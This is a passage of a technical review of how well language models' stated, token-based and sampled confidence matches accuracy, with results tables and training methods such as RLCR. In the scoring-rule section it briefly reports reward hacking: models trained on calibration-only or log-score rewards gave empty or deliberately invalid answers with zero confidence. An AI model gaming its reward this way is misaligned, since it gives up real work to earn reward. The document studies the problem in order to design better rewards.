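In tests with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six datasets, both repairs led to lower ECE and higher AUROC than standard PPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. A version of PPO that used the same confidence prompts but the original reward model was less well calibrated than PPO-M, which is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes part of the overconfidence.

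But neither repair trains the model to state the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of earning 1 point more than the average and a 30% chance of earning 1 point less. The expected adjustment under PPO-C is then $0.8\,(s - 0.5)$, which is highest at a stated confidence of 100%. The adjustment is linear in $s$, like the penalty $|p - y|$, so it also favors exaggeration. PPO-M only teaches the reward model that high ratings belong on good answers and low ones on bad answers, not when a rating of 70% would be right. With a reward based on the Brier score, the expected reward would be highest when the model stated the true probability.

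### Percentages that hardly vary

When a prompt simply asks for a percentage, many models give nearly the same one every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of models under several wordings of each prompt, found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Google's Gemma-3-4B was right on 15.7% of questions and had an ECE of 0.783 for its stated confidence, compared with 0.497 for its token probabilities. The worst failures came when accuracy was low and the first token's probability was spread over several options, but the model still stated high confidence.

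Larger models did better in tests by Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), reported in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. The table compares a prompt that asks for an answer and a single confidence value with the team's own prompt, which asks for a probability for every possible answer. The tests used three collections of multiple-choice questions, two of them medical, and two collections of open questions.

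| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, single value | ECE, distribution | AUROC, single value | AUROC, distribution |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-30B | Multiple choice | 0.639 | 0.313 | 0.171 | 0.656 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Multiple choice | 0.663 | 0.241 | 0.143 | 0.689 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1 | Multiple choice | 0.720 | 0.263 | 0.136 | 0.648 | 0.760 |
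| Qwen3-4B | Open | 0.303 | 0.630 | 0.331 | 0.645 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-30B | Open | 0.435 | 0.519 | 0.274 | 0.626 | 0.681 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.583 | 0.285 | 0.094 | 0.712 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4.1 | Open | 0.672 | 0.277 | 0.100 | 0.679 | 0.718 |

With the single-value prompt, the larger models may look better calibrated mainly because they are right more often, while their average stated confidence seems to stay roughly the same. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the eight rows of the table, that sum lies between 87% and 98%, although accuracy ranges from 30% to 72%. GPT-4.1's sum on multiple choice is higher than Qwen3-4B's.

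A model that gives about 95% confidence whatever the question is equivalent to the constant model, so a covariate shift towards harder questions makes it overconfident. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* also cites earlier evidence that a model's self-assessment can be informative on familiar data but less informative under shift.

Published results on leading models conflict. Lovering and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues (2024) reported good calibration for GPT models, while Phan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, reported poor calibration. When a model's confidence hardly varies, its measured calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Stronger models have replaced GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 since Wang and colleagues tested them, so the values in the table may not apply to the best current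 chatbots.

The single values still contained some information, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.71, but not enough to make up for the overconfidence. GPT-4.1's Brier score on multiple choice was 0.263, worse than the 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20 it would have scored by always stating 72%, its actual accuracy.

### How the request changes the number

Asking GPT-4.1 for a distribution instead of a single value roughly halved its ECE on multiple-choice questions, from 0.263 to 0.136, and raised its AUROC from 0.648 to 0.760, while its accuracy barely changed, from 72.0% to 71.4%. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from how it converted its information into stated confidence. Its Brier score fell to 0.163, lower than any constant confidence could achieve at that accuracy.

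Wang and colleagues' prompt requires the probabilities to add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to alternatives lowers its confidence in its main answer. On open questions, the prompt includes "none of the above" for answers the model hasn't listed. Removing the requirement to add up to 1 raised GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple choice to 0.223, and removing "none of the above" raised its ECE on open questions from 0.100 to 0.126.

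Some of the benefit comes from rescaling alone. When the team dropped the requirement and rescaled GPT-4.1's numbers themselves, its ECE on multiple choice was 0.109, better than when the model did the scaling. On open questions, however, the team's rescaling gave an ECE of 0.125 and lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674. Distributing the probability while reasoning therefore seems to help a model's confidence separate correct answers from incorrect ones, at least when the model has to generate the alternatives itself.

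Other prompts replace percentages with words. One in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten classes, from "No chance" for probabilities below 10% to "Almost certain" for those above 90%. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B was reasonably well calibrated with a class-based prompt, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The model used both ends of the scale but favored the upper end. A shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 gave an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.68. The questions also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but both results show that stated confidence can be useful without special training.

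A prompt can also fail to produce a number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* counts unreadable replies separately from miscalibrated ones, because an ECE computed only from readable replies can make a prompt look more reliable than it is.

### Stated percentages and token probabilities on the same facts

*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) compared stated percentages with token probabilities on simple facts about animals. Four open models (Qwen, GLM, Nemotron and Gemma) judged 15 attributes, such as whether an animal lays eggs, for 101 named animals. Sengupta either took the model's token probabilities for the possible answers or asked it for a percentage, then averaged the results across the four models.

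The two methods were about equally accurate, at 88.7% for token probabilities and 87.9% for stated percentages. Their ECEs were also close, at 0.095 for token probabilities and a slightly better 0.089 for stated percentages. But stated percentages had a worse average logarithmic score (log loss), at 0.51 compared with 0.30 for token probabilities. The models stated exactly 0 or 100 in 89–99% of cases, and between 10% and 21% of their most confident values (10% or below, or 90% or above) were wrong.

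ECE did not show the difference because it counts a gap of 10 points the same everywhere on the scale. If a model is right on 90% of yes/no questions and gives every answer 80%, its ECE is 0.10 and its log loss is 0.36. If it gives every answer 99.9%, its ECE is still about 0.10, but its log loss is 0.69. In Sengupta's test, the stated percentages were too extreme, while the token probabilities were often too cautious, and 98% of the attributes with a token probability of about 75% were true. An error at 0% or 100% has infinite log loss unless the evaluator limits how extreme a forecast can be, so the exact difference in log loss between the two methods depends partly on that limit.

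The lack of intermediate values also makes stated percentages hard to correct. A correction fitted on known answers could change every "100" to 90, which would fix the average but wouldn't separate the doubtful answers from the rest. Token probabilities sometimes keep that information even when they are too extreme. For Gemma, 94.7% of them were below 1% or above 99%, yet dividing the underlying scores by about 6.5 before the softmax reduced its log loss from 0.693 to 0.261.

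Token probabilities were no better than the frequencies of each attribute within an animal's class, such as birds or mammals, which had a log loss of 0.25. When Sengupta used token probabilities and stated percentages separately to plan which questions to ask before a decision, stated percentages did as well on two datasets and worse on a third. The facts were simple and may have been in the models' training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about difficult questions.

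### What the number depends on inside the model

Although many stated percentages are poorly calibrated, a model's confidence rating can depend on the answer it gave as well as on the question. Kumaran and colleagues showed this by intervening in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question together with its own earlier answer, then asked for a confidence rating. When they blurred the activity for the answer's tokens on questions where the model had been confident, its rating fell to the lowest class.

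The model also appears to form its assessment before it is asked for a rating. When the team took the activity at the line break right after the answer in a low-confidence case and copied it into a high-confidence case, the stated confidence fell. Copying in the other direction raised it. The same change one token later had no such effect. Each token's activity can depend only on earlier tokens, so at the line break the model has not yet processed the request for a rating. Preventing the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer made little difference, which suggests that the model retrieves an assessment it has already made.

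This assessment draws on more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues, who work for Gemma's developer, conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of its answer. These percentages measure how well each predicts stated confidence, not how accurate that confidence is. The average log probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

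Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tested more directly whether stated confidence tracks the truth, using two models with 3 billion parameters. They took questions that the models had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer with the correct one, and asked for the confidence again. It should have risen, but it did so only in some cases. In others it hardly changed or fell sharply. Where it fell, the models were more confident in their own mistake than in the correct answer.

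In the cases where confidence fell, the team traced the preference for high numbers to a small part of each network. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74–79% of that preference, and largely the same components produced it across three datasets. The team then shifted the activity of the ten most important components by a fixed amount for all questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.492 to 0.111 and its Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130.

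The results for Llama-3.2-3B need more caution. Replacing the components' activity with an average lowered its ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, but its Brier score was 0.161, about what a constant confidence of 20% would score if a fifth of the answers were right (0.16). The intervention may therefore have replaced a nearly constant high confidence with a nearly constant low one. A milder shift had a worse ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146, which suggests that it preserved more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

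*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that, in the models they studied, the direction of internal activity that encodes calibration is at right angles to the one that encodes stated confidence. Pushing the activity along one direction therefore doesn't move it along the other. The two can still rise and fall together from question to question, as height and weight do on the perpendicular axes of a graph, so stated confidence can still be related to correctness, and the finding is compatible with Gemma's AUROC of 0.71.

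Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model encodes and what it writes. Before they trained their model to state its confidence, its last layer put most of the probability on high confidence numbers, whether the answer was right or wrong. Its internal activity still contained a weak signal related to confidence, and training made that signal much more visible in the stated number without lowering accuracy.

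## Confidence from repeated sampling of a language model

A user can ask a language model the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree, instead of asking the model how sure it is. This works even for a chatbot that outputs only text.

### From repeated answers to a number

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks each token at random, according to its probabilities. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls this randomness. The model divides each token's score by $T$ before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor the more likely tokens.

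The best-known way of comparing the answers is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers at a temperature of 1 and use a second language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

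$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Suppose ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1. Agreement, the share of answers in the largest group, is 0.7, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has the same agreement but an entropy of 0.94. Researchers can compare agreement directly with accuracy because it is already on a scale from 0 to 1. They can use entropy only to rank answers until they fit a conversion to that scale.

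Both numbers depend on the sampling settings. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the expected agreement from 70% to 84%, although the model itself has not changed. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.14 when the true share is 0.7. The grouping can also be wrong. One model, when asked when a television service was launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted this as disagreement.

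In Farquhar and colleagues' tests across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no labelled questions, so it has no fitted relation that could fail on new ones.

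### Samples compared with ensemble members

The weather model FGN produces 14 forecasts from each of its four networks. Repeated answers from one language model are like the 14 forecasts from one of those networks, because no other models contribute answers.

For $M$ separately trained models with answer probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, the entropy $H$ of the average splits into two parts:

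$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The first part is the average entropy of the members. The second is their disagreement, measured by how far each member's probabilities are from the average (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL). For answers in words, this formula is the counterpart of the variance formula for deep ensembles. Sampling one model estimates only that model's entropy, $H(p_1)$. If one model always answers "Sydney" and another always answers "Canberra", each has an entropy of 0, however many samples a user draws. Averaging their probabilities gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, all from disagreement.

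Variation among one model's samples can still reveal a lack of knowledge, not just chance, because pretraining with the logarithmic score rewards a model for spreading its probability over answers that it can't tell apart. But sampling can't reveal a misconception that the model learned in training, because the model repeats it every time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes the same limit, noting that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own answer distribution.

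### Calibration after pretraining

Sampled confidence can be well calibrated even though nobody trained the model for it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size.

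The explanation builds on Błasiok and colleagues' theorem that a model is calibrated if no relabelling of its forecasts lowers its loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its sampled answers agree. Lowering the probability of every wording of its most common answer would then reduce its pretraining loss. To make that adjustment from the first token, the model needs an internal estimate of the distribution of its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the link between calibration and loss, but only partly prove that pretraining finds such improvements.

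The theory predicts that calibration can fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model can't predict its final answer at the start. Pretrained models that reasoned this way were indeed underconfident on mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of the sampled answers.

The theory covers only questions like those in the training data. It also requires the loss to be at its minimum, in this limited sense, on each collection of questions separately. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible for a collection that resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. Rare types of question have little influence on the loss, so the theory gives little reason to expect calibration on them.

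### How later training narrows the answers

Training that rewards right answers can make a model agree with itself more often than it is right. Suppose a model can't distinguish between a set of questions, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. Under the logarithmic score, the best policy is to answer A with a probability of 60%, so that agreement matches accuracy. Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

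$$0.6p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The model then gives the same answer every time and is right 60% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of this kind of reinforcement learning. Preference training has a similar effect if the reward model scores A higher than B, although developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model.

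Nakkiran and colleagues saw the change in three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version further trained to imitate example answers were both trained with the logarithmic score. Both were better calibrated than a version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

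In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped the answers by how many pairs of characters they shared. All ten fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the pretrained Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for its fully trained version. In the Mistral family, the share was 0% after pretraining, 1.5% after imitation training and 4.0% after DPO. For Tulu-3, which went through both DPO and reinforcement learning, it was only 0.5%, so the effect of training depends heavily on the recipe. Because the grouping depends on shared characters, more uniform wording could explain part of the increase.

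Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also narrows the distribution. According to *The Invisible Leash* (2025), this training reduced the entropy of the final answers in every model tested. For DAPO-32B, entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61, while accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%. Some of this narrowing is justified, since a model that is right more often should give the same answer more often. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) provides clearer evidence of a problem. Across 256 sampled answers per question, entropy fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions that the original model almost never solved. On harder questions, the trained models often concentrated on wrong answers.

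A model may still be able to list plausible alternatives that repeated sampling misses. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this kind of reward to make medical diagnoses. When they sampled it three times, 62% of the diagnoses in each set were distinct. When they asked it for three diagnoses in one reply, 99% were distinct, and the average number of correct ones per set rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.67.

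Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied again but may not restore what training removed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) raised it until a trained model's output was as varied as the original's, but this did not fully restore the range of problems it could solve. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead proposes changing the reward so that training improves the calibration of the sampled answers themselves.

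### Errors that every sample repeats

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), keeping only high-agreement answers hardly reduced GPT-4.1's error rate on GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions. The model's most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, and on 48% of those with an agreement of at least 0.8 (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). In a repeat of the test, GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.41. A smaller model was just as accurate, but its answers agreed less often and it was better calibrated. The narrowing of answers would produce this pattern, but the study does not identify the cause.

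Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined a consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives in all of 15 samples and also at a temperature of 0. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors, which could make sampled confidence less useful as models improve.

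The team tested methods of detecting errors on four models, two from the Qwen family, one Llama and one Mistral. Semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with AUROCs of 0.82–0.92, but from consistent errors with only 0.36–0.54. The low values follow largely from the definition of consistent errors, which are those on which the samples agreed. The average log probability of an answer's tokens is more informative here because it doesn't use agreement. It also did worse on consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.46–0.63, compared with 0.65–0.86 on inconsistent ones.

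Liu's results on TruthfulQA don't depend on selecting errors by agreement. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.511 there, compared with the 0.790 Farquhar and colleagues found on more ordinary questions. The models were different, and Liu used a small language model to judge the answers, which may have lowered the score. Still, Farquhar and colleagues said their method does not address systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

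Comparing different models can reveal many of these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer and a second classifier on another model's activity as it processed the same answer, then combined the two. This raised the AUROC for consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when the training and test questions came from different datasets. The second model was usually larger, so greater knowledge may explain part of the gain, but even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model helped with answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

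The two models in each pair differ in size and usually in developer, not just in their random starts, so the pairs are not deep ensembles in the strict sense. These differences may be an advantage, because copies of one model trained on the same text would be more likely to give the same wrong answers.

### A calibrator trained on pairs of answers

Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, therefore train a calibrator that predicts agreement from a single answer. They sample two answers to each of several hundred questions and record a 1 if the answers agree and a 0 if they don't. One pair is weak evidence about its question, but the average over many questions is informative. If 65 of 100 pairs agree among answers with a token probability of about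 0.9, the calibrator changes 0.9 to 0.65. The calibrator uses isotonic regression, which preserves the order of the scores. The starting score can be the token probability or a score trained on the model's internal activity.

No step requires the correct answers. With $S$ as the chance that another sample would agree and $C$ as the calibrator's output, Zollo and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| = O_p\bigl(n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}\bigr),$$

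where $n$ is the number of questions used to fit the calibrator. The proof holds for any starting score, but it requires the new questions to come from the same distribution. The bound also shrinks slowly, since reducing $n^{-1/6}$ by half takes 64 times as many questions, and the team acknowledges that it isn't tight for the numbers they used.

The theorem concerns agreement and not truth. If $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

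$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

The theorem limits only the first term on the right-hand side. If a model's sampled answers agree 90% of the time but are correct 50% of the time, a perfect calibrator of agreement outputs 0.9, which is 0.4 higher than the model's accuracy.

The team tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and six of them on factual questions. The table shows the average ECE when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, and when they differed in language or dataset.

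| Source of confidence | Same dataset, mathematics | Same dataset, factual | New language, mathematics | New dataset, mathematics | New dataset, factual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Calibrator on token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Calibrator on trained score | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
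| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Zollo and colleagues state that such a shift "nullifies the distribution-free guarantee". When the language changed, the calibrator on the trained score still had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But when the mathematics dataset changed, its ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.095, barely better than that of uncorrected token probabilities. The calibrator on token probabilities did worse than the uncorrected probabilities, so the relation between token probability and agreement must have differed between the two datasets.

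Agreement with 100 samples hardly changed, because it involves no fitting and is computed separately for each question. It also discriminated best on the original datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.685 for the calibrator on the trained score. But it was much less well calibrated on factual questions than on mathematics, so the relation between agreement and truth varies greatly with the subject.

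A user can refit the calibrator for new questions by sampling two answers to each of several hundred of them. To check whether agreement still matches accuracy, the user needs to know the correct answers to some of the questions.

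## Training language models to state confidence with proper scoring rules

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually rewards a model for correct answers, whatever confidence it states. Developers can add a proper scoring rule to the reward, so that the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability that its answer is correct.

### Rewarding correct answers alone

In correctness-only training, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$, the expected reward is

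$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot 0 = p.$$

The reward does not depend on the stated confidence $q$. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average whether the model states 30% or 99%, so the reward does not train the model to state an accurate percentage.

The percentage can still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce both it and the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Correctness-only training raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered its ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. ECE fell because accuracy rose more than stated confidence did. An overconfident model's average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so here it rose from 93% to 100%. The trained model must therefore have stated almost 100% every time, and its AUROC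 was only 0.50. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The team asked this model for a percentage only after training, which might have produced unnatural numbers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) started from models that had already learned to include a confidence value in every response, with similar results. Training only for correctness on mathematics reduced the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.644 to 0.502 and of a 30-billion-parameter model from 0.609 to 0.528. The sum of accuracy and ECE again rose to almost exactly 100% for both models.

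### Adding a penalty for misstated confidence

Damani and Puri's team calls its alternative RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It subtracts a Brier score from the reward for correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

Averaging over right and wrong outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1 - q)^2 + (1 - p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

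If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.09 on average, and stating 0.9 scores 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27.

Damani and colleagues prove two properties of this reward, and both follow from the formula. For any given answer, stating a confidence of $p$ maximizes the expected reward. That maximum is $p^2$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. If the model could replace its 30% guess with an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward would rise from 0.09 to 0.36.

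The second property matters because a calibration penalty alone can reward wrong answers. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets a perfect Brier score if its stated confidence is 0. When the team trained a model on the Brier score without the correctness term, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy and ECE were both zero.

The correctness term has to be large enough to outweigh this temptation. Suppose a right answer earns $\lambda$ and the model pays a penalty $S(q, c)$ under some proper scoring rule. If the model always states the true $p$, its expected reward grows with $p$ at the rate

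$$\lambda - \bigl[S(p, 1) - S(p, 0)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the extra penalty for stating $p$ when the answer is right instead of wrong. For the Brier score it equals $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is enough. For the logarithmic score it equals $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so Damani's team requires a bounded rule. With the logarithmic score and $\lambda = 1$, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right and is stated with 30% confidence earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The honest answer scores better only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

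To see whether a model would exploit this, the team built a game in which the model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The prompt also allowed the model to decline by giving an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score declined nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version still answered questions, with an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and an ECE of 0.07 instead of 0.03. Clipping the stated confidence to between 1% and 99% would also help in principle, because the bracket would then be at most 4.6, and a reward of 4.6 for a right answer would remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

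### Scoring only the confidence

Another way to avoid sabotage is to fix the answer before scoring the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) let the model answer first, then ask for its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10 and reward only that number, using a clipped logarithmic score. The model can't raise its reward by answering badly, because the training step treats the answer as given. For the same reason, this training doesn't improve the answers.

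Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, their method takes the probability $\pi_i$ that it would write each possible confidence value $i$ from 0 to $N$, and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} \pi_i \left(c - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write. Reinforcement learning estimates such an average by sampling numbers, but ConfTuner computes it exactly, so training takes much less compute. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors with 2,000 examples, whereas each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one processor of the same type.

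Li and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is lowest only when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to the true $p$. If $p$ is 0.7, always writing "70" gives an average penalty of 0.21. Writing "60" half the time and "80" the other half still averages 70, but the average penalty rises to 0.22.

### RLCR on HotpotQA and elsewhere

Damani's team used RLCR to train a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the team had removed one or both of the relevant ones from two thirds of the questions to vary how much information was missing. In each response, the model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and stated a confidence.

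For comparison, the team built separate predictors of whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Two were further copies of Qwen2.5-7B that read the question and the full response, one trained on cross-entropy and the other on the Brier score. Like the pLDDT head in a protein model, they predict the error of a prediction already made. A third was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the answering model's last-layer activity. The table also includes the average token probability of the answer. The HotpotQA test used questions with both relevant paragraphs present. The last two columns are averages over TriviaQA and SimpleQA (trivia), MATH-500 and GSM8K (mathematics), CommonsenseQA, and GPQA (science).

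| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six others | AUROC, six others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only training, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate classifier, cross-entropy | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Separate classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
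| Answer token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lost almost no accuracy on HotpotQA, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for correctness-only training, and was slightly more accurate on the other datasets. On those datasets, its stated confidence was also slightly better calibrated than the cross-entropy classifier's, with an ECE of 0.21 compared with 0.24. But both methods were much better calibrated on the training task. RLCR's ECE was seven times as high on the other datasets, and the classifier's was more than three times as high.

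RLCR's small advantage in ECE also depends on one dataset. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, RLCR had an ECE of 0.34 and the classifier 0.64. Averaged over the other five datasets, the classifier was slightly better, at 0.16 to RLCR's 0.18. On held-out questions with paragraphs removed, as in training, RLCR's ECE was 0.08 and the classifier's was 0.13, so the earlier figure of 0.03 is not quite the error on the training distribution.

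RLCR has a clearer lead in discrimination. Its AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.68 elsewhere, so it separated right from wrong answers about as well on unfamiliar tasks, even though its confidence percentages were inaccurate. RLCR was right on 91% of CommonsenseQA questions with an ECE of 0.30, and on 12% of SimpleQA questions with an ECE of 0.34. Errors that large are only possible if it was underconfident on CommonsenseQA and overconfident on SimpleQA, with average confidences of roughly 61% and 46%. Its confidence was therefore higher on the dataset where it was more accurate, but much too close to the middle of the scale on both, differing by only about 15 percentage points when accuracy differed by 79.

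CommonsenseQA also shows that results from a single test can mislead. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 there, far better than RLCR's 0.30, because it stated nearly 100% confidence on every question and happened to be right 91% of the time. On GPQA, the same near-certainty gave it an ECE of 0.60.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on other datasets. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other datasets.

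In a second experiment, the team trained on mathematics problems. On mathematics, RLCR and both separate classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. On five datasets outside mathematics, RLCR's ECE was 0.25, the Brier classifier's 0.27 and the cross-entropy classifier's 0.33. RLCR's stated confidence therefore isn't better than a separate classifier on every measure, but it needs only one model.

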